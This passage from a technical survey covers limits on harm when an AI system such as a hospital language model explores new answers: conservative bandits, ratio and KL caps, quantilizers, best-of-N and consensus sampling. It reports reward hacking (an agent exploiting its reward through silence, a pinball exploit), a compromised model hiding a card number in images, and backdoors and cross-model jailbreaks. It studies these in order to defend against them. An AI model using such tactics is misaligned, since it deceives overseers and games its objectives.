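(1 − ρ) × baseline action + ρ × random direction,

where ρ is the share given to exploration. If the weights have length at most S, a random direction of length 1 has an expected reward of at least −S. The blend therefore earns at least (1 − ρ)r − ρS, where r is the baseline's expected reward. This is at least (1 − α)r as long as

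ρ ≤ αr/(r + S).

With r = 0.5, S = 1 and α = 0.1, the largest safe ρ is 1/30. In the worst case the blend earns 0.483 − 0.033 = 0.45, exactly the minimum.

The learner keeps playing such blends until it has enough data in every direction to confirm that the best action is safe. The best action exceeds the required minimum by at least Δ + αr, so it passes the safety check once the uncertainty about every action is below half that amount. From then on, the learner picks the most promising action among those that are safe under every set of weights in its confidence set.

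The learner learns slowly from small steps because the noise in the rewards does not shrink with the steps. At ρ = 1/30, it needs about 900 blended trials to learn as much about a direction as it would from one full trial. Moradipari and colleagues prove that the number of these cautious rounds grows only with the logarithm of the horizon, whereas Khezeli and Bitar's bound grows with its square root. But Moradipari and colleagues' bound grows like 1/α⁴, while CLUCB's bound on baseline rounds grows at worst like 1/α². Halving α could therefore multiply the number of cautious rounds by 16 instead of four.

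In one simulation, the baseline was worth 0.5 and α was 0.2, so every action had to be worth at least 0.4. The blends earned about 0.475, and the expected reward rose as the learner moved to better actions.

Extensions to several learners differ in whom they protect. In *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits*, all learners in a network play the same action, and the constraint applies to the reward averaged over the network. Suppose the baseline is worth 0.5 at each of two hospitals and the constraint allows a 10% shortfall. An action worth 0.9 at one hospital and nothing at the other would then satisfy the constraint in every round. The paper's introduction describes the requirement as applying to each learner, but its formula lets one learner's gain offset another's loss.

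*Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* instead applies the constraint to each task separately. The learner shares what it learns about the features across tasks, but a gain on one task cannot offset a loss on another. *Distributed Multi-Task Learning for Stochastic Bandits with Context Distribution and Stage-wise Constraints* (2024) covers learners that are given only a probability distribution over situations. For example, if a hospital knows which ward a question came from but not which patient asked it, an answer can be safe on average for the ward but unsafe for that patient.

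### Limits on harm, expected and actual

The same approach works with a separate limit on harm. *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints* (Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett, 2024) requires the expected cost of every action to stay below a limit τ. The learner starts with one known safe action, with reward r₀ and cost c₀. The regret bound contains the factor (1 − r₀)/(τ − c₀), so learning is slow when the safe action is already close to the limit. With r₀ = 0.8 and τ = 0.10, the factor is 4 if c₀ is 0.05 and 20 if c₀ is 0.09.

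An action with a low expected cost can still have a high actual cost. *Safety by Design* (Dragazis and Pacchiano, 2026) requires the learner to keep the actual cost below a ceiling with a chosen probability in each round. In its model, the learner chooses a dose, and a higher dose increases the reward, the cost and the randomness of both.

Suppose the full dose has an average cost of 0.20 with a noise level of 0.1, and the ceiling is 0.25. A rule on expected cost allows the full dose. To keep the actual cost under the ceiling with 99% probability, Dragazis and Pacchiano's formula adds a margin of about 0.30 to the average and allows only about half the dose. (This assumes that cost and noise are both proportional to the dose.)

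In simulations, the actual cost exceeded the ceiling in 0.02% of rounds under this rule, compared with 13% to 24% under a rule on expected cost, depending on the ceiling. This is strong evidence that the two rules can differ greatly in practice, although the simulated noise followed the proof's assumptions.

When harm is recorded only as yes or no, limiting the probability of harm to 1% is the same as limiting expected harm to 1%. A hospital that labels each answer as harmful or harmless therefore gains nothing by switching from one rule to the other, and under either rule 100 of 10,000 patients could still be harmed.

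### Written answers cannot be blended

The blending method needs a set of actions in which every point between two actions is also an action. Moradipari and colleagues assume this, and they also assume that the set contains every vector of length 1 or less. Pacchiano and colleagues' algorithm for checking each action needs only that every available action can be mixed with the safe one in any proportion. A drug trial may come close to this. Khezeli and Bitar suggest treating each option as a mixture of treatments, though the reward would be linear only if the drugs worked independently.

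Answers written in words do not meet this condition. The hospital has no answer to give that is halfway between "take it with food" and "stop taking it", even though a computer can average the feature vectors a language model produces for them. The hospital also cannot reduce an answer the way a dose can be reduced in Dragazis and Pacchiano's model, where a dose of zero is always safe. Withholding an answer may itself harm a patient.

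The hospital can instead choose between the two answers at random. If the baseline answer is worth 0.5 and an untested answer might be worth nothing, giving the untested one with probability 0.1 yields an expected reward of at least 0.45. Each patient's expected reward then meets the stage-wise standard with α = 0.1, but on average one patient in ten still receives the untested answer and may get a reward of zero.

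This is an A/B test on 10% of the traffic. If the untested answer is worthless, about 100 of the first 1,000 patients get a worthless answer, as many as the running total allows after 900 baseline answers. Randomising spreads the risk more fairly, because the hospital can use the same probability for dialysis patients as for everyone else. It also makes a long run of worthless answers very unlikely. But it guarantees only the expected result, so a patient who gets a worthless answer is no better off.

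Pacchiano and colleagues give an algorithm that chooses at random from a finite list of options while limiting the expected cost of the choice. They limit the expected cost rather than the cost of each action because checking every action often makes a learner too cautious. When the options are separate texts, the stricter rule can prevent exploration altogether. If a new answer might be worthless and nothing links it to answers already tested, the learner can't show that it is safe without serving it.

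### What the features leave out

Features can supply that link, because a new answer may resemble tested ones. The guarantee then depends on whether the features capture what matters to the patient. Suppose an answer that names no dose is worth 0.6 to everyone, while naming a dose is worth 0.9 to most patients but 0.1 to the one in ten who have kidney disease. If the features leave out kidney disease, naming a dose has an expected reward of 0.82 given any patient's features, which is above 0.6, so it passes the test. Even a stage-wise constraint therefore allows losses for some patients to be offset by gains for others with the same features.

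Recording kidney disease as a feature is not enough, because a weighted sum gives naming a dose the same effect for every patient. If one answer in ten in the data names a dose, regardless of who asked, the best-fitting weighted sum predicts about 0.75 for naming a dose to a kidney patient, well above the 0.54 required at α = 0.1. The true value is 0.1. More data of the same kind only tightens the estimate around the wrong value. A third feature, for answers that name a dose to a kidney patient, would solve the problem, but the designers would have to know they need it.

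A language model can produce thousands of features from a text, some of which may capture such combinations. Dragazis and Pacchiano tried this with records of ageing batteries. Gemma, a language model from Google, turned descriptions of the last five time steps into 2,048 features. The electric current served as the dose, the change in voltage as the reward and the temperature as the cost. But they fitted a linear model to about half of the data and then treated it as the truth when they tested their algorithm. The test therefore shows that the algorithm can run with features from a language model, but it doesn't show that reward or harm is linear in them.

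More features also slow learning. CLUCB's bound on the number of baseline rounds grows with the square of the number of features, so going from four features to 2,048 multiplies the bound by about 260,000. The bound is probably far too pessimistic in practice, but with 2,048 features it gives the hospital no useful guarantee.

Most of the simulations cannot test whether rewards are linear, because they generate rewards from a linear formula. Cheng ran each setting 256 times and found no violations, but notes that this result is compatible with a true violation rate of up to 1.16% for a single setting. Cheng also says the results do not establish safety when rewards are nonlinear or the weights change over time.

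Pacchiano et al. and Dragazis and Pacchiano both extend their methods to nonlinear rewards and costs. The designers choose a class of possible functions, and the algorithm rules out those that fit the data poorly. The regret bound then depends on the "eluder dimension" of the class, which roughly measures how long a learner can keep encountering situations whose outcomes it can't predict from earlier ones. The safety proof still requires the true cost function to be in the chosen class. For written answers, the designers would have to justify that assumption before the system serves its first untested answer.

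## How much can harm grow if a new policy stays close to the old one?

A hospital that can't predict which new answers will do harm can still limit how far the new policy departs from the old one. If no response becomes more than β times as likely as it was under the baseline, expected harm is at most β times the baseline's. This bound holds even if nobody measures harm while the system runs or defines what counts as harm. But it is much weaker than a guarantee that expected harm won't increase.

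### The ratio bound

For a given prompt, let π₀(y) be the probability of response y under the baseline, π(y) its probability under the new policy, and h(y) the harm it does, which is zero or more. If π(y) ≤ β · π₀(y) for every y, then

Σ π(y) · h(y) ≤ Σ β · π₀(y) · h(y) = β · Σ π₀(y) · h(y).

With a ratio cap of β, the new policy's expected harm is at most β times the baseline's. If the hospital's baseline gives dangerous dosage advice once in 1,000 answers, a policy with a cap of 2 gives it at most twice in 1,000. Every other harm can also at most double, including harms the hospital has never thought of.

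Without knowing something about the harm, we can't guarantee a smaller factor than β. If the only harmful response is one that has become exactly β times as likely, harm also grows by a factor of β. A system that always answers can guarantee no increase in any possible harm only if β = 1, which means it must be identical to the baseline. Probabilities add up to 1, so no response can become less likely unless another becomes more likely.

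The proof also requires harm to be non-negative, so the hospital can't subtract benefits from it. Suppose one baseline answer in 100 does a patient 100 units of good and another one in 100 does 100 units of harm. The baseline's average net harm is zero, so the bound, which is β times that average, is also zero. But a policy that never gives the good answer and gives the bad one twice as often stays within a cap of β = 2, and its net harm averages 2 units per answer.

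### Quantilizers and best-of-N

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), designed the *quantilizer* to improve on a trusted policy while keeping a ratio cap. The quantilizer, described in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), ranks the actions of a base distribution by their estimated value and picks one at random from the top fraction q. If q is 0.1, each action in the top tenth becomes ten times as likely as before, and every other action gets probability zero. The ratio cap is 1/q, so sampling from the top 10% causes at most 10 times the expected harm of following the base distribution, and sampling from the top 1% at most 100 times.

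Taylor also proved that this is the best use of a given cap. To get the highest expected score when no action may become more than β times as likely as under the baseline, we raise the top-scoring action to its limit, then the next one, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. The new policy then chooses only from the top-scoring actions that make up 1/β of the baseline's probability. A system that instead maximises a weighted sum of score and similarity to the baseline may always choose the same action. If the baseline chose that action one time in a million, it becomes a million times as likely.

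*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) splits true performance into the score the system is given and a hidden part that the score leaves out. If the hidden part can be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad, a quantilizer has no guarantee, for the same reason as in the example with 100 units of good and harm, and only plain imitation has one. The forum post *when to use quantilization* therefore adds the easily overlooked condition that the system must not reduce the frequency of very large unseen benefits.

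Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks where the score was a poor guide to performance. In one, a pinball game, a system could score well by trapping the ball between two bumpers indefinitely. On all three tasks, the quantilizers beat systems that simply maximised the score, but they clearly beat plain imitation on only one. On the pinball task, the only one where the theoretical guarantee applied, they did somewhat worse than imitation. These quantilizers were neural networks trained to copy the top-scoring human demonstrations, so nothing enforced the ratio cap exactly.

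Sampling can cap the ratio between an answer's probability under the new policy and its probability under the baseline, π₀(y). Suppose a hospital draws 100 answers from its baseline language model, ranks them with a reward model and serves one of the top ten at random. On average, the sample contains 100 · π₀(y) copies of any answer y, and each copy has at most a one in ten chance of being served. The new policy therefore serves y with probability at most 10 · π₀(y), which caps the ratio at 10.

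Best-of-N draws N answers from the baseline π₀ and serves the one with the highest score. The sample contains N · π₀(y) copies of an answer y on average, and the system can serve y only if there is at least one copy, so it serves y at most N times as often as the baseline does. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives the same limit in logarithmic form. The limit doesn't depend on the reward model, so it holds even if an attacker controls the scores. If the baseline gives a harmful answer 100 times in a million, best-of-64 gives it at most 6,400 times in a million, or 0.64% of the time. A good reward model would bring the number below 100.

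The cap is useless for more common harms. If the baseline harms one patient in 50, 64 times that rate is more than 100%. A hospital that wants to use best-of-64 needs a baseline whose harm rate is far below one in 64, and it needs data about the baseline to choose a suitable β.

### Small changes add up over a text

The cap has to apply to the whole response. Suppose a steering method makes each token at most 1.1 times as likely as the baseline would. The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a 100-token response could become up to 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800, times as likely. To keep that ratio to at most 64, the method could make each token only about 1.04 times as likely.

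Conversations have the same problem. If the baseline's harm rate is at most one in 10,000 whatever the patient and the system have said before, ten best-of-64 answers contain at most 0.064 harmful ones on average. But some harms come from the conversation as a whole, such as gradually persuading a patient to stop treatment. Over ten answers, the cap on how much likelier those harms can become than under the baseline is a factor of 64¹⁰, or more than a billion billion. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games, where an agent also makes many choices in a row.

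### Why a KL limit is weaker

Many developers limit the KL divergence instead of the likelihood ratio. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns to earn a reward, they commonly subtract from the reward a penalty based on the model's KL divergence from the base model. A very large ratio on a rare response adds little to the KL divergence, as the earlier comparison of best-of-2 with best-of-20 showed.

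Suppose a policy raises the rate of a harmful answer from 0.0001 to 0.1 and otherwise changes as little as possible. With natural logarithms, which give KL divergence in units called nats, the cost is

0.1 · ln(0.1/0.0001) + 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.9999) ≈ 0.6 nats.

A policy that raises harm a thousandfold can have a smaller KL divergence from the baseline than best-of-64, which raises harm at most 64-fold. The KL divergence of best-of-64 can be up to ln 64 − 63/64, or about 3.2 nats.

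The next table compares the highest rate of a harmful answer under a ratio cap of 64 with the highest rate under a KL limit of 3.2 nats.

| Baseline rate | Ratio cap of 64 | KL limit of 3.2 nats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.64% | about 42% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.0064% | about 27% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.000064% | about 20% |

Making the baseline 10,000 times safer lowers the worst case 10,000-fold under the ratio cap but only halves it under the KL limit. This is because the KL divergence needed to make a rare event more likely depends on the logarithm of its original probability.

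These are worst cases, and a typical policy trained under a KL limit may behave much like best-of-N. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) studies a simplified model in which tokens are independent and each adds a fixed amount to the reward. It proves that for long texts, best-of-N with N = exp(D) is almost equivalent to the highest-scoring policy under a KL limit of D.

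That policy multiplies each response's baseline probability by exp(λ · score), for some λ, then rescales the results to sum to 1. If one rare response has an extremely high score, its likelihood ratio can be enormous. But if every score lies between 0 and 1, the multipliers lie between 1 and exp(λ), and rescaling can't raise them, so the ratio is at most exp(λ). A developer could therefore cap the ratio by bounding the reward, as long as training reaches this policy.

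A limit on total variation distance can protect less well than a limit on KL divergence. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to the same set of responses. A limit of 0.1 lets a policy respond 10% of the time with something the baseline never says. A finite KL limit at least rules out any response to which the baseline gives zero probability. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prefer KL for this reason in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*.

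### When the baseline is itself an imitation

Cohen and colleagues' main objection to KL limits is that a base model is trained to predict what people write, so it only approximates the people we might trust. Suppose people would never give a certain answer, but the base model gives it once in 1,000 times. A policy identical to the base model has a KL divergence of zero from it, and the people's divergence from the base model is only 0.001, but the policy's divergence from the people is infinite. A ratio cap has the same weakness because it limits harm to β times the base model's harm, and that limit may be far more than the people's harm.

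The gap matters most in new situations. Cohen and colleagues consider an ideal imitator that weighs every computable hypothesis about how people behave and favours the simpler ones. Their argument has four steps:

1. Take any hypothesis that has predicted people well so far. A second hypothesis says that people behave the same way until some new event, such as the first question about a new drug, and from then on do whatever maximises the reward.
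2. Until that event, both hypotheses make identical predictions, so no amount of data can separate them.
3. If describing the second hypothesis takes 20 extra bits, its weight is at least 2⁻²⁰ of the first one's, or about one in a million. The imitator must therefore give the reward-maximising behaviour some probability after the event.
4. A policy that waits for the event and then switches to this behaviour for good has a KL divergence of at most about 20 bits (14 nats) from the imitator, however long it goes on acting.

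The behaviour is dangerous if the reward is a poor guide to what people want. More training data barely helps, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions despite being trained on enormous datasets.

A ratio cap on the whole course of action would limit the harm better than a KL limit. If the imitator gives the bad behaviour a probability of one in a million, a cap of 64 limits it to 64 in a million, while a KL limit of 3.2 nats allows it 27% of the time. But if the caps apply to each response separately, they multiply, and after a few responses the policy could switch completely to the bad behaviour.

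Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an open language model. A trained agent played a teacher and earned a reward when a student, played by the base model, replied in a positive tone. The agent had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for a 256-token conversation. With 20 nats, it learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. The agent used most of its KL budget to establish the silence in the first few turns, and continuing it then added almost no KL divergence. With 10 nats, the agent did the same less reliably.

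In paired comparisons, GPT-3.5 preferred the base model's conversations to the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time and to the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time. In longer conversations with the same total budget, the agents were silent at least as often even though the KL divergence per token was lower, so a low per-token figure is not reassuring. The experiment is good evidence that a modest budget can allow a lasting change of behaviour, but it doesn't test the theorem, which is about an ideal imitator. Silence is also a mild failure. Cohen and colleagues discarded one of the four 10-nat runs because its agent had not learned to earn much reward.

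Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic imitator. It keeps every hypothesis that is still plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person for help. If one of these hypotheses correctly describes the people being imitated, the imitator is no more likely than they are to take any given action. Any KL limit or ratio cap relative to the imitator then also holds relative to the people. The researchers had no practical way to compute such an imitator, but they suggest that several models together might approximate it.

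### Consensus sampling

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, also combine low probabilities with the option of not answering, but they use real models instead of hypotheses. Suppose the hospital has k models and believes that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which. For each prompt, the algorithm does the following:

1. It picks one of the k models at random and draws an answer y from it.
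2. It computes the probability that each of the k models gives to y.
3. It accepts y with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these values divided by the average of all k.
4. If it rejects y, it starts again. After R rejections it abstains.

With three models, two of them safe, the algorithm accepts an answer with probability 0.015/0.02, or 75%, if the models assign it probabilities of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03. If the compromised model assigns probability 0.5 to a harmful answer and the safe models each assign it 0.0001, the algorithm accepts it about 0.06% of the time.

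The proof is short. In any one round, the probability of drawing y is the average of all k values. Multiplying this by the acceptance probability leaves the average of the s lowest values, so over R rounds the probability of returning y is at most R times that average. The s lowest values for y cannot average more than the values from any particular s models, including the s safest. Adding up over all harmful answers gives

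risk ≤ R × (average risk of the s safest models).

This is a ratio bound with β = R, where the baseline is a random choice among the safe models. Kalai and colleagues also show that the result is the same as drawing R answers from the safe models and letting the attacker pick one or force an abstention, which gives the attacker exactly as much power as someone who controls the scores in best-of-R.

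Consensus sampling is designed for harms that no inspection can find, such as a message hidden in an ordinary-looking image. In a small test with 30 prompts, two sources were the same image model, and the third hid a credit card number in its images. Choosing a source at random would return a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling never returned one, and it abstained on 37% of prompts at R = 1 and on none at R = 4. With only 30 prompts, the true rates of hidden numbers and abstentions at R = 4 could each be as high as 12%. The test was also unusually favourable because the two sources that hid nothing were identical.

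How often the algorithm abstains depends on the models' *overlap*. The overlap of two models is the sum, over all answers, of the lower of the two probabilities they assign. It is 1 if the models are identical and 0 if they never give the same answer. If the algorithm accepts an answer with probability Z in each round, it abstains after R rounds with probability (1 − Z)ᴿ. If two of three models are safe and have an overlap of 0.2, Z is at least 0.1. With R = 20, the algorithm then abstains at most about 12% of the time, but its risk could be 20 times that of the safe models.

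Overlap can be tiny for long texts. If two models overlap by 0.95 on every token, their overlap on a 200-token answer could be as low as 0.000035, and the algorithm would almost always abstain. Overlap may be higher in practice, because a good model tends to continue in the style of the text so far, whichever model wrote it. It is also much higher for short or constrained answers, such as yes or no. Kalai and colleagues suggest having a small trusted model write the final answer with hints from larger ones, but they leave most of this to future work.

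Agreement between models is not evidence of safety if they share faults. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) tested four models from different families on reasoning. When all four agreed, they were right 99.5% of the time on a set of mathematics problems, but only 77% and 70% of the time on two harder sets of questions, GPQA and MMLU-Pro. Those tests measured correct answers, not harm, but safety training can have common gaps too. Kalai and colleagues note that some jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safety training, work on many models. They expect their method to be more useful against backdoors, where an attacker would have to plant the same hidden behaviour in more than k − s models.

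### A version that always answers

In *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), Cui, Fu and colleagues argue that consensus sampling abstains too often, and that compromised models can make this worse by giving good answers very low probabilities. They propose *reliable consensus sampling*, which never abstains. After R rejections, it takes the rejected answers with the highest acceptance probabilities, up to s of them. For each answer, it adds up the k − s highest probabilities that the models give it, then returns the answer with the largest total.

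In simulations with an unsafe minority, their method had a safe rate of 83%, compared with 20% for the original. When the unsafe models colluded, the rates were 68% and 1%. The safe rate is the share of trials that end with an answer drawn from a safe model, so every abstention counts as a failure. In the first setting, the original abstained in 72% of trials, but 72% of the answers it gave came from safe models. The safe rate also doesn't depend on an answer's content. Consensus sampling may return an unsafe model's answer because the safe models would have been about as likely to give it, and this still counts as a failure.

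The risk bound from Cui and colleagues has an extra term, (1 − Z)ᴿ · ρ, where ρ is the chance that the final choice is harmful. This term can be large when Z is small, although they call it negligible because Z is above zero. If Z = 0.0001 and R = 64, the final step supplies more than 99% of the answers, and the proof doesn't limit ρ. Kalai and colleagues had already proved that no rule that always answers can guarantee a factor below 1/Z, which is 10,000 in this example, when it isn't told which models are safe.

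The final step can even favour an attacker. Suppose there are three models with no overlap, two of them safe, and R = 2. The compromised model always gives the same harmful answer, with probability 1. The algorithm draws two answers, rejects both, and passes both to the final step. If either came from the compromised model, the final step picks the harmful answer, because no long answer from a safe model has a probability close to 1. This happens five times in nine, compared with one time in three if a model were picked at random. With more rounds, the first filter may remove the harmful answer.

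A simpler option for a hospital with a trusted baseline is to use the baseline's answer whenever consensus sampling abstains. This adds at most the baseline's own risk. If the baseline and the safe models each harm one patient in 10,000 and R = 10, the total risk is at most 11 in 10,000. When the new models rarely overlap, nearly every patient gets the baseline's answer, so the hospital gains little from the new models.

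## When does choosing the highest-scoring answer do worse than not choosing?

Best-of-N does worse than serving the base model's first answer when too many of the highest-scoring answers are bad. Suppose 99% of the base model's answers to a prompt are worth 0.5 and the other 1% are worthless, but the reward model gives the worthless ones its highest scores. Best-of-N then serves a worthless answer whenever its sample contains one, so the expected true value is 0.5 · 0.99ᴺ. This falls from 0.495 at N = 1 to 0.452 at N = 10 and 0.183 at N = 100.

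This reward model would look good in most tests. If it scores the worthless answers 0.51 and the others 0.5, it is exactly right about 99 answers in 100. The average score of the served answers also rises with N, so a hospital that tracked only the scores would think the system was improving. The N-fold cap on harm gives no protection here at N = 100.

### Regret, error and coverage

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies a system that can draw answers from a base model and score them, but never sees their true reward. For a single prompt, the paper defines *inference-time regret* as the expected true reward of a comparator policy minus that of the answer the system returns. The paper's bounds on this regret depend on two quantities.

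The reward model's error, ε, is the root-mean-square difference between its score and the true reward over the base model's own answers. In the example, it is √(0.01 · 0.51²) = 0.051. Developers can keep ε small by training the reward model on such answers. But best-of-N returns a different mix of answers, in which the reward model's mistakes may be far more common.

The other is *coverage*, or how well the base model's samples include the comparator's answers. The coefficient C is the comparator's probability of giving an answer divided by the base model's, averaged over the comparator's answers. A lower C means better coverage. If the base model is right 5% of the time and the comparator always gives those same right answers, in the same proportions, each is 20 times as likely under the comparator, so C = 20.

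For rewards between 0 and 1 and a large enough N, the regret of best-of-N is at most of order

C · ln(1/ε)/N + √N · ε.

The term with C falls as N grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain an answer as good as the comparator's. The term with √N rises, because a larger sample contains more answers that the reward model overrates. With the best choice of N, the bound is of order (C · ε²)^(1/3), ignoring logarithms.

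Huang and colleagues prove that this dependence on ε is a real weakness of best-of-N. In some cases with good coverage, its regret is at least of order ε^(2/3) for every N, while the best possible method achieves √C · ε. Ignoring constants, if ε = 0.001 and C is near 1, best-of-N's regret is at least 0.01, while the best possible method's is about 0.001. Best-of-N matches the best possible order if no answer's likelihood ratio under the comparator is much above the average. This holds when answers are either right or wrong, because the ideal comparator makes every right answer more likely by the same factor.

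### When the comparator is the base model

To ask whether best-of-N is no worse than its base model, we make the base model the comparator. Then C = 1, and only the reward model's error can cause a loss. For any new policy, let w be the likelihood ratio of an answer and C_w the average of w² over the base model's answers, which is the new policy's own coverage coefficient. The change in true reward is the change in score plus the average of (w − 1) · (true reward − score). The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits how negative that average can be, so

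gain in true reward ≥ gain in score − ε · √(C_w − 1).

Best-of-N never lowers the expected score, and its likelihood ratio is at most N, so C_w is at most N. Its reward can therefore fall below the base model's by at most √(N − 1) · ε. In the example, this bound is 0.153 at N = 10, where the actual loss is 0.043. At N = 100, the bound is 0.507, which is more than the base model's reward, and the actual loss is 0.312.

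A better proof could not tighten the bound much. Suppose all the error is in the highest-scoring 1/N of answers, each worth √N · ε less than its score. For large N, best-of-N returns one of these answers about 63% of the time, so it loses about 0.63 · √N · ε on average. Huang and colleagues also show that, for any policy, some true reward consistent with the reward model's error makes the two sides of the general inequality equal, provided the range of the true reward is unrestricted.

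If a hospital's baseline is its base model, worth 0.80, then α = 0.1 allows a loss of up to 0.08. Under the √(N − 1) bound, ε must be at most 0.02 for N = 17 and at most 0.01 for N = 65. With the example's reward model, which is wrong about only one answer in 100, N can be at most 3. If the hospital allows no loss, the bound permits only N = 1.

The hospital can do much better by counting the gain in score. Suppose the reward model only passes or fails answers, 80% of them pass, and the system picks at random among those that pass. As N increases, the gain in score and √(C_w − 1) then grow in the same proportion. The inequality guarantees no loss at any N as long as ε² is at most 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. If true rewards are also 0 or 1, the reward model can misjudge up to 16% of answers without breaking this guarantee. A larger N is harmless here because it can't single out the worst of the passing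 answers, as it could with finely graded scores.

All of this applies to each prompt separately. A reward model that scores 5% of answers incorrectly overall might incorrectly score most answers to questions about dialysis.

### Pessimism about high scores

The same inequality suggests a better rule, which is to raise the score but subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model. Huang and colleagues' algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, aims for the policy that maximises

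expected score − κ · (C_w − 1)/2,

where a larger κ means more caution. For each prompt, it does the following:

1. It draws N answers from the base model and scores them.
2. It finds a cutoff c for which the values max(0, (score − c)/κ) average 1 over the sample. These values are the target likelihood ratios.
3. It draws N new answers and accepts each with probability equal to its target ratio divided by (1 − c)/κ, the largest ratio possible.
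4. It serves the first answer it accepts. If it accepts none, it serves one more draw from the base model.

In the example with κ = 0.05, the cutoff is about 0.45. The worthless answers become only 1.2 times as likely as before because their score of 0.51 is barely above 0.5. The true value is 0.494. Best-of-N uses only the ranking, not the size of the difference. If the reward model had given the worthless answers a score of 1, they would make up 11% of the answers served, and the true value would be 0.446.

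With the right κ, the algorithm's regret is of order √C · ε, which is the best possible, and its guarantee doesn't get worse as N grows. We can also calculate the constant for the comparison with the base model. The base model's penalty is zero, so the chosen policy's gain in score must be at least its own penalty. Combining this with the inequality limits the loss to ε²/(2κ), apart from a sampling error that shrinks as N grows. With the example's ε of 0.051, the hospital could keep the loss below 0.08 by setting κ = 0.017, and could draw as many samples as it likes. It still has to know ε, and the bound on the loss is zero only if the reward model is perfect.

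Sriraman and Block propose a quantilizer that picks from N sampled answers with a ratio cap of β, a simpler rule that also sets caution separately from sample size. They prove that any loss, measured by win rate against the base model, is at most of order β times the share of answer pairs that the reward model misranks, plus 1/N. With β = 10, worthless answers in the example are chosen at most about 10% of the time, so the true value stays near 0.45 for any large N, whereas under best-of-N it goes to zero as N grows.

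### What happened on maths questions

Huang and colleagues compared best-of-N with their algorithm on school maths problems (GSM8K), harder competition problems (MATH), and college-level maths and chemistry. They generated about 20,000 answers per question and set N to 8,192. The table shows some of the percentage changes in accuracy relative to the base model, for a weak reward model (OASST) and a stronger one (ArmoRM).

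| Base model, task | Best-of-N, weak scorer | Pessimism, weak scorer | Best-of-N, strong scorer | Pessimism, strong scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | −12.1 | +4.2 | +63.7 | +53.2 |
| Mistral-7B, MATH | −20.1 | +10.3 | +102.1 | +91.4 |
| Llama-3-3B, GSM8K | −4.4 | +5.2 | +30.5 | +29.7 |
| Phi-3-mini, GSM8K | −5.6 | +0.9 | +13.1 | +12.4 |
| Phi-3-small, MATH | −4.9 | −1.9 | +8.4 | +12.7 |

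In all five rows, choosing the highest-scoring of 8,192 answers with the weak scorer did worse than not choosing. Pessimism removed the loss in four of them, and in the fifth the remaining loss was within the standard error of 3.2. With the strong scorer, pessimism usually reduced the gain from choosing.

The comparison favours pessimism because the researchers used the best κ in each case but left N at 8,192. When they also tuned N, the two methods performed about equally. In the tests that varied N, they served the best-of-N answer whenever their algorithm accepted nothing. A hospital that wants protection against a bad reward model should keep the original rule, which serves a fresh draw from the base model instead.

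### Whether quality declines, and where

The mean squared error treats all of the base model's answers alike, but best-of-N mostly serves those with the highest scores. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, work with a curve Q(u), the average true reward of answers that score higher than a share u of the base model's answers. The true value of best-of-N is then

∫₀¹ Q(u) · N · uᴺ⁻¹ du.

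At N = 69, half the answers served come from the top 1% by score. The effect of adding one more sample depends mainly on the slope of Q near u = 1 − 1/N, so true quality can start to fall only if Q turns down near the top.

Gui and colleagues prove that, as N grows, true quality has no more peaks and troughs than Q has. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) makes a claim that is too strong, that true quality changes direction at most once for any bounded true reward. Suppose the lowest-scoring 90% of answers have a true quality of 0.5, the next 9.9% have 1, the next 0.099% have 0 and the top 0.001% have 1. Average true quality is then 0.55 at N = 1, 0.95 at N = 30, 0.10 at N = 10,000 and almost 1 at N = 1,000,000, so it changes direction twice.

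The integral also gives a simple condition under which best-of-N is no worse than the base model at any N. At every score threshold, better answers must be at least as likely to pass as worse ones. This is true whenever the score is the true reward plus an error that doesn't depend on quality. Gui and colleagues show that what happens at large N then depends on how common very large errors are:

- With normally distributed errors, more samples always help.
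- With Laplace errors, where large errors are more common, quality levels off above the base model's average.
- With heavy-tailed errors, where extreme ones are more common still, quality rises and then falls back to the base model's average, but not below it.

Choosing the highest-scoring of N answers can do worse than the base model only if the errors in the score depend on the quality of the answer. Suppose half the answers are good (worth 1) and half are bad (worth 0), and the noise in the score has a standard deviation of 1 for good answers and 2 for bad ones. An answer that scores 2 is twice as likely to be good as bad, but one that scores 6 is about 1,500 times as likely to be bad as good. At N = 2, 59% of the chosen answers are good, but as N grows this share falls below the base model's 50% and towards zero.

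A reward model could behave like this if it has seen few bad answers of a certain kind, but the evidence suggests that such failures are uncommon and concentrated. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five public sets of tasks, with 32 answers per prompt. In six of the 65 combinations of reward model and task set, the top eighth of answers by score was worse than average, and all six were in code generation. With three of the reward models, choosing the highest-scoring of N programs gave less accurate code than not choosing, for every N above 1. By N = 32, the share of correct programs had fallen by 0.171 with InternLM2-7B, 0.165 with Starling-7B and 0.076 with Nemotron-340B, so large reward models can fail this way too. With a fourth, Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy peaked at N = 2 and had fallen by 0.059 from there by N = 32.

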